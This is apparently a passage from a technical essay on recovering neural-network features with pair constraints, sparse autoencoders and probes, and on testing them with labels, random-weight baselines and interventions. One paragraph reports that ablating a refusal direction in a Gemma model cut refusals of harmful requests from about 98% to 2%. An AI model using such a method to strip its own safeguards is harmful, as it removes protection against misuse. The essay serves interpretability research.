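The last condition on sharing fails if two factors always change together, since no comparison could then separate them. Activations in superposition violate other conditions too. A smooth function that maps factors into fewer dimensions can't have a smooth inverse. Concepts such as "dog" and "animal" aren't independent, and many concepts are either present or absent. Locatello and colleagues accept that their assumptions may not hold in practice, but their algorithms, which estimate how many factors change in each pair, learned the factors reliably on five image datasets.

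The result that comes closest to activations is in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*. The method trains an autoencoder on the differences between the activations of paired texts, without being told which concepts changed. Concepts that stay the same cancel out, so only the directions of the concepts that vary within pairs matter. The theorem makes four assumptions:

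- Activations are a linear function of the concepts.
- The directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent, so there can be no more of them than dimensions.
- The changes are diverse enough to span all the varying concepts.
- For each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged include changes in every other varying concept, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

With the first three, an autoencoder that reconstructs the differences perfectly finds the right space but may mix the concepts within it. With all four, and with the average number of active units limited to the true average number of changes, it recovers each concept's direction up to order and scale.

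This allows some superposition. In the triangle, pairs that vary only features 1 and 2 meet the second assumption because f1 and f2 are linearly independent, but pairs that vary all three features don't, because three directions can't be independent in two dimensions. A layer with a thousand neurons could therefore represent many thousands of features and still meet the assumption, as long as no more than a thousand ever vary within the pairs. Pairs of carefully edited texts might meet this condition, but random pairs of sentences probably wouldn't.

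On-off concepts break the requirement that changes vary continuously, which can make a wrong explanation sparser than the true one. Suppose two concepts change together in 80% of pairs, and each changes alone in 10%, always by plus or minus one. Representing these changes with the true directions takes an average of 1.8 active units per pair. With the wrong directions f1 + f2 and f1 − f2, it takes one unit when both concepts change and two when only one does, for an average of 1.2.

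In tests on Gemma-2-2B, the paper measured the correlation between the learned units and the true concepts, where 1 is perfect. On a small dataset with two correlated concepts, the new method scored 0.90, compared with 0.58 for a large published sparse autoencoder and 0.77 for a linear probe trained on labels. On more realistic data, the probe did better, scoring 1.00 for sycophancy and 0.90 for refusal, compared with 0.71 and 0.62 for the new method. These results favour labelling a concept when people can name it.

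Shi and colleagues point out that such theorems apply to a network's activations only if their assumptions hold or another result covers the violations. A unit with a recognisable meaning isn't evidence that either condition is met.

### Clustering, autoencoders and probes compared

The same pair of pictures can therefore require a different constraint in each method. A plain car and an empty street are a must-link for a cat probe because neither shows a cat, but they are a cannot-link for overlapping clusters if they have nothing in common.

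| | Clustering | Sparse autoencoder | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | A neuron, an input or a learned direction | Usually an input, through its code | An input |
| Must-link | The items have the same cluster or, with overlap, share at least one | The codes share an active latent | Both inputs have the concept, or both lack it |
| Cannot-link | The items have different clusters or, with overlap, share none | The codes share no active latent | Exactly one input has the concept |
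| Is the concept named? | No | No | Yes |
| What the constraint cannot fix | A method that allows only one cluster per item | A concept that no combination of latents can detect | A correlated concept that the examples never separate |

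## How to test whether the recovered features are the model's own

Suppose a constrained method returns a set of overlapping features, and one of them seems to mean "cat". Saying that the method has "recovered" this feature could mean that it fits the answers people gave, that it matches what people call a cat, or that the network uses it. A feature can pass a test of one claim and fail a test of another:

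| Claim | Test | A feature that passes this test but fails another |
|---|---|---|
| It satisfies the given pairs | Count the broken constraints | A private latent that responds only to two must-linked pictures |
| It matches a human concept | Compare it with new answers or concept labels | A car feature that the rest of the network ignores |
| The network uses it | Change the feature and predict how the output will change | A neuron that promotes "John" in prompts about two unrelated Johns |

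The car feature could go unused in the three-neuron layer, where cat is (1, 1, 0) and car is (0, 1, 1), if the next layer takes input only from neuron 1. A probe can still detect cars perfectly, and an overlapping clustering method can still put every picture with a car in one cluster. But adding or removing (0, 1, 1) never changes neuron 1, so the car feature has no effect on the network's output.

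In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Most people would say that the two prompts have nothing in common, and the resulting cannot-link constraint would push a method to split a neuron that seems to have one function.

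### Comparing features with answers and labels

A flexible method can satisfy nearly any set of constraints, so counting the ones it breaks is a weak test. A better test uses pairs in which neither picture appears in any training pair, because a method that has memorised something about each picture could otherwise still do well. The test should also report results separately for "yes" pairs, which share a concept, and "no" pairs, which don't. If only 0.4% of pairs share a concept, a method that always answers "no" is right 99.6% of the time.

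Good results on held-out items don't rule out a mismatch. Zhang and colleagues looked for latents that matched first letters in 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B. A rule describing the latent for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The latent also responded to tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox", so, like the latent for S, it tracked something closer to "b near the start". Only 5% of the latents chosen for a letter approximately matched that letter.

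If we know the correct clusters, we can compare them with the recovered ones by overlapping normalised mutual information, the score used in the community experiments. One common version works like this:

1. Treat each correct cluster as a yes-or-no question about every item.
2. Find the recovered cluster that leaves the least uncertainty about the answer, and record the share of the uncertainty it removes.
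3. Do the same in the other direction, from recovered clusters to correct ones, and average the results.

Suppose equal numbers of pictures have only a cat, only a car, both, or neither. A partition gives each of the first three groups its own cluster and leaves the other pictures unassigned. Knowing whether a picture is in the cat-only cluster removes only 31% of the uncertainty about whether it has a cat. The partition scores 0.35 overall, even though all its clusters are pure. Two overlapping clusters, one for cats and one for cars, would score 1.

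In a synthetic network, where the researcher has chosen the feature directions, we can instead compare the learned directions with the planted ones. We have to match them one-to-one, so that each learned direction counts for at most one planted feature. Otherwise, a single direction halfway between the tabby and Siamese directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to both, would count as recovering both features even though we can't use it to tell them apart.

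### Autoencoder latents and concept annotations

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent comparison with human concepts. The researchers used two collections of photographs that people had already labelled, one of birds with 312 attributes such as leg colour, and one of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. They trained four designs of sparse autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on embeddings from the image models CLIP and DINOv2.

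They first matched latents to concepts. A latent counts as present in a picture if it is active at all, and the F1 score measures its agreement with the label. To allow for feature splitting, they also matched each concept to a group:

1. Choose the latent that best matches the concept, favouring purity over coverage.
2. Remove the labelled pictures that this latent already covers.
3. Choose the latent that best matches the remainder, and stop after three latents or when the score no longer improves.

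The group counts as active if any of its latents is. Groups consistently matched the concepts better than single latents did. Choosing complementary latents was essential. With groups of up to ten latents from a Matryoshka autoencoder with 2,048, this procedure scored 0.40 on the everyday scenes, compared with 0.16 for simply taking the ten best individual matches. (Both scores are after subtracting what an untrained autoencoder achieves.)

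Treating a group as active when either of its latents is active would merge a tabby latent and a Siamese latent back into "cat". But this doesn't fit the paper's own example, in which one latent responds to stripes and another to bellies, because the group would also respond to striped wings and plain bellies. "Striped belly" requires both latents to be active at once, as in the combinations Zhang and colleagues studied.

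A good match could still come from a correlated concept. For "sports ball", the four pictures that most strongly activated one matched latent were all about tennis, but at least one had no visible ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird or remove one kind of object from a scene, which left 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes after filtering. If an edit turns a plain breast into a striped one, the group for "striped" should switch on and the group for "plain" should switch off. The score is the average change in the first group minus the average change in the second. A perfect score would be 2 for birds and 1 for scenes, where the edits only remove objects.

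The matching and editing tests sometimes disagreed. For TopK autoencoders on CLIP embeddings of birds, the matching score rose up to 2,048 latents, but the editing score peaked early and then fell sharply. On scenes, the matching score generally rose with more latents, but the editing score eventually fell for most designs. Across all the scene autoencoders, the correlation between the two scores was close to zero for groups and negative for single latents. A researcher who used only the labels would therefore often choose too large an autoencoder.

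Groups for attributes that nobody had edited still changed in 21% of cases on birds and 12% on scenes. Klotz and colleagues call these rates low, but 21% seems high for attributes that should have stayed the same. They estimate that up to about 10% of the bird pairs they hadn't checked by hand contain mistakes, so faulty edits may explain some of the changes.

The same edited pairs could test features recovered from must-links and cannot-links. They would still only show what makes a feature respond, because the edits change the picture rather than the feature itself, so the ignored car feature in the three-neuron layer would get a perfect score.

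### Random networks and repeated runs

Klotz and colleagues also tested whether each measure could distinguish trained autoencoders from an untrained one. Their own two scores could, but the untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones on one older measure of whether inputs keep the same neighbours. This control is useful, but it can't show whether the image models learned a given feature, because the embeddings still came from trained models.

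To test whether the recovered features are the model's own, we need to compare them with features from a network with random weights. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. The latents received interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. A random network can preserve much of the structure of its input, so a latent may respond to a particular word even though the network has learned nothing about language.

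A constrained method needs the same control. We would run it twice with the same pairs, once on the trained network and once on a copy with random weights, and compare how well each result predicts held-out answers. If both predict them equally well, the method has probably found similarities that were already in the inputs. Those similarities could still be useful for sorting pictures, but they would not be evidence of what the network learned in training.

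It also helps to repeat the fit with different seeds, since many autoencoder latents found in one run don't appear in the next. But constraints make agreement between runs easier to achieve and less informative, because the same pairs bias every run in the same way. One false constraint could make all the runs agree on the same wrong feature, so each run should use a new set of pairs as well as a new seed.

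### Interventions that change behaviour

To show that the network uses a feature, we have to change the feature and correctly predict what happens. RAVEL, a benchmark published in 2024, does this with facts about entities such as cities. Suppose a method identifies a candidate feature for a city's country. The researcher takes that feature's value from a prompt about Tokyo and inserts it into a prompt about Paris. The model should now output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there. The score is higher when the intended attribute changes and the others stay the same, so a feature that mixes country with language scores poorly.

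SAEBench, a 2025 collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes RAVEL and several other interventions. Two of the others switch off the latents for one concept and measure the effect on classifiers trained on the activations. Their results are weaker evidence because the classifiers aren't part of the network. In the three-neuron layer, removing the car feature would make a car classifier fail without changing the network's output.

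Removing a feature and adding it can also give different results. Rumbelow found a region of activations in a Gemma model that contained most of the prompts the model refused. Removing that region's direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from about 98% to 2% in the best run. Adding the direction made the model produce broken refusals, such as endless repetitions of "I". Refusal evidently depends on something along that direction, but the direction isn't the whole mechanism. A test of recovered features should therefore try both interventions and compare their effects with those of same-sized changes in random directions, because a large enough push in almost any direction will disrupt a model.

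### An experiment with planted features

A synthetic network would be a good place to start testing pair constraints, because we would know the right answer. The design below is a proposal, and its exact numbers matter less than the comparisons.

The layer has 100 neurons and 200 features with random directions. 150 of the features each appear in 2% of inputs. Each of the other 50 is a special case of a different one of those 150, as "dog" is of "animal", and appears in 1% of inputs. These nested features should cause absorption, which sparsity encourages and must-links could correct. If all the features were independent, an ordinary autoencoder might find them without help. Only half of the features affect the network's output, so the experiment can also test whether interventions identify the ones that do.

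The method receives 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 constraints. The pairs are either random or selected because several unconstrained fits disagree about them, and either none or 10% of the answers are wrong. That makes 16 conditions, each of which we would repeat with ten different networks and sets of pairs. There are four comparisons:

- The same method without constraints.
- Ten unconstrained fits, with the answers used only to choose the best one.
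- The constrained method with shuffled answers, which have the same numbers of "yes" and "no" but no information.
- A probe for each feature, trained with the same annotation effort.

Random pairs will probably do badly. Only 5.8% of them share a feature, so 1,000 pairs contain about 58 must-links, and most features have none. If 10% of the answers are wrong, there would be about 52 correct must-links and 94 false ones. Even 10,000 random pairs contain about four that share any given common feature. Most of the information would have to come from cannot-links, and sparsity may already supply much of it.

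If a label takes as long as a comparison, 10,000 answers give the probes 50 labels per feature. For a feature that appears in 2% of inputs, only about one of 50 randomly chosen inputs would be labeled "yes". The probes should therefore also be trained on actively selected examples.

The result would support the idea if 100 or 1,000 selected pairs recovered clearly more planted features than either unconstrained method, say 20 more of the 200. The improvement should extend to inputs outside the compared pairs, remain when some answers are wrong, and disappear when the answers are shuffled. The recovered features should also predict which outputs change after an intervention. Matching the probes would be a strong result, because the pair method isn't given a list of concepts.

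A benefit that appeared only with 10,000 pairs, or only on the inputs in those pairs, would count against the idea. If shuffled answers helped as much as real ones, the penalty would be improving the fit without using the information in the answers. If using the pairs to choose among ten ordinary fits worked equally well, they would still be useful, but there would be no reason to put them in the loss. If the probes found many more features for the same effort, the annotator's time would be better spent naming concepts.

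Success on planted features wouldn't guarantee success on a real network, whose features may not be fixed directions. The next step would be to test the method on a trained model, using labelled and edited inputs, a copy of the model with random weights, and interventions. Single neurons should be one of the baselines. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labels, but steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

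### Who answers the questions

People are the obvious source of answers if the aim is to match human concepts, but they are slow. A language model could compare 10,000 pairs of texts far more quickly. Like people, though, it would judge the texts rather than the network's activations, and it might make the same mistake on every similar pair. People should check a sample of its answers, especially the "yes" answers when those are rare.

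A newer possibility is to describe the activations directly in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description. The rebuilt vectors explain 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. To compare two inputs, we could generate a description of each one's activation and check whether the descriptions share a theme.

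The training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions usually get the theme right but can contain false details, such as the name of a king in a passage that mentions only his dynasty. Questions about broad themes would be safer than questions about details. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet that would normally end in "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit theme in the description to a mouse theme and added the resulting difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended only about half the time.

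Descriptions of this kind also can't add information missing from the activations, such as the difference between the full and empty inputs in the triangle example. Agreement between these descriptions and the recovered features wouldn't be strong evidence, because both come from the same activations. Researchers who get their training pairs from a tool should use people or interventions to test the features.

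Anthropic's interpretability team has had mixed results with such tools. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that the team was shifting from trying to explain models completely to safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. Turning activations into text was proving tractable, and Anthropic already used the tools as the basis for monitors in production, but the team didn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That is a good reason to treat their pair judgements as noisy.

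### Concepts that people don't have

All of these sources except the activation tools describe inputs as people or language models see them. In 2025, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued that models have concepts that people have no words for. The first-letter latents are a modest example, since few people would think of "b near the start" as a concept. Zhang and colleagues tested human concepts in the same Gemma autoencoders and found that only 0.3% led to a latent that led back to the same concept. They also found coherent but unfamiliar combinations of latents, such as one for "add", "insert" and "delete".

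Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the company Goodfire, that the classic examples of superposition were misread. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started with one meaning and expanded to related ones. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would probably put a cannot-link between them, and a method that enforced it would split a connected feature in two.

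Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports it by finding that neurons are sparse and easy to describe. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons that 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons grew about twentyfold. Individual neurons might therefore be readable even if the whole computation is hard to follow. If Cammarata is right, though, pair statements have far fewer mixed neurons to separate than the cat-and-car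 neuron suggested.

Some measures of polysemanticity assume that human categories are the right ones. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) defines an index that multiplies three scores for how well a neuron's strongest inputs divide into groups, one of which is agreement with labelled categories. A neuron could therefore get a low score even if its inputs fell into two clear groups, because nobody had labelled those groups.

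Rumbelow raises a similar concern about clustering. Researchers can easily adjust a method until its regions look sensible to people, even if the network represents the concept in some stranger way. Rumbelow also points out that people can't list everything they should look for. For instance, a probe for harmfulness may do well on all the kinds of harm its designers thought of but miss another kind that the model represents.

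A constraint is only a hypothesis, which an intervention can reject. The cannot-link between the two "John" prompts amounts to the hypothesis that the network has separate features for the Gospel and the password cracker. We can test this by removing the supposed Gospel feature and checking whether the model still produces "John" for the password cracker. If it doesn't, the network was using a shared feature, and we should drop the constraint even though the annotator was right that the prompts have nothing else in common.

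This reply works only for concepts that somebody proposes. An annotator's answers about pairs can't reveal a similarity that the annotator doesn't see, and pressure to satisfy the pairs could keep the method from learning features that represent it. A safer method would apply the pair penalties to only some of its features and leave the others free to fit the activations.
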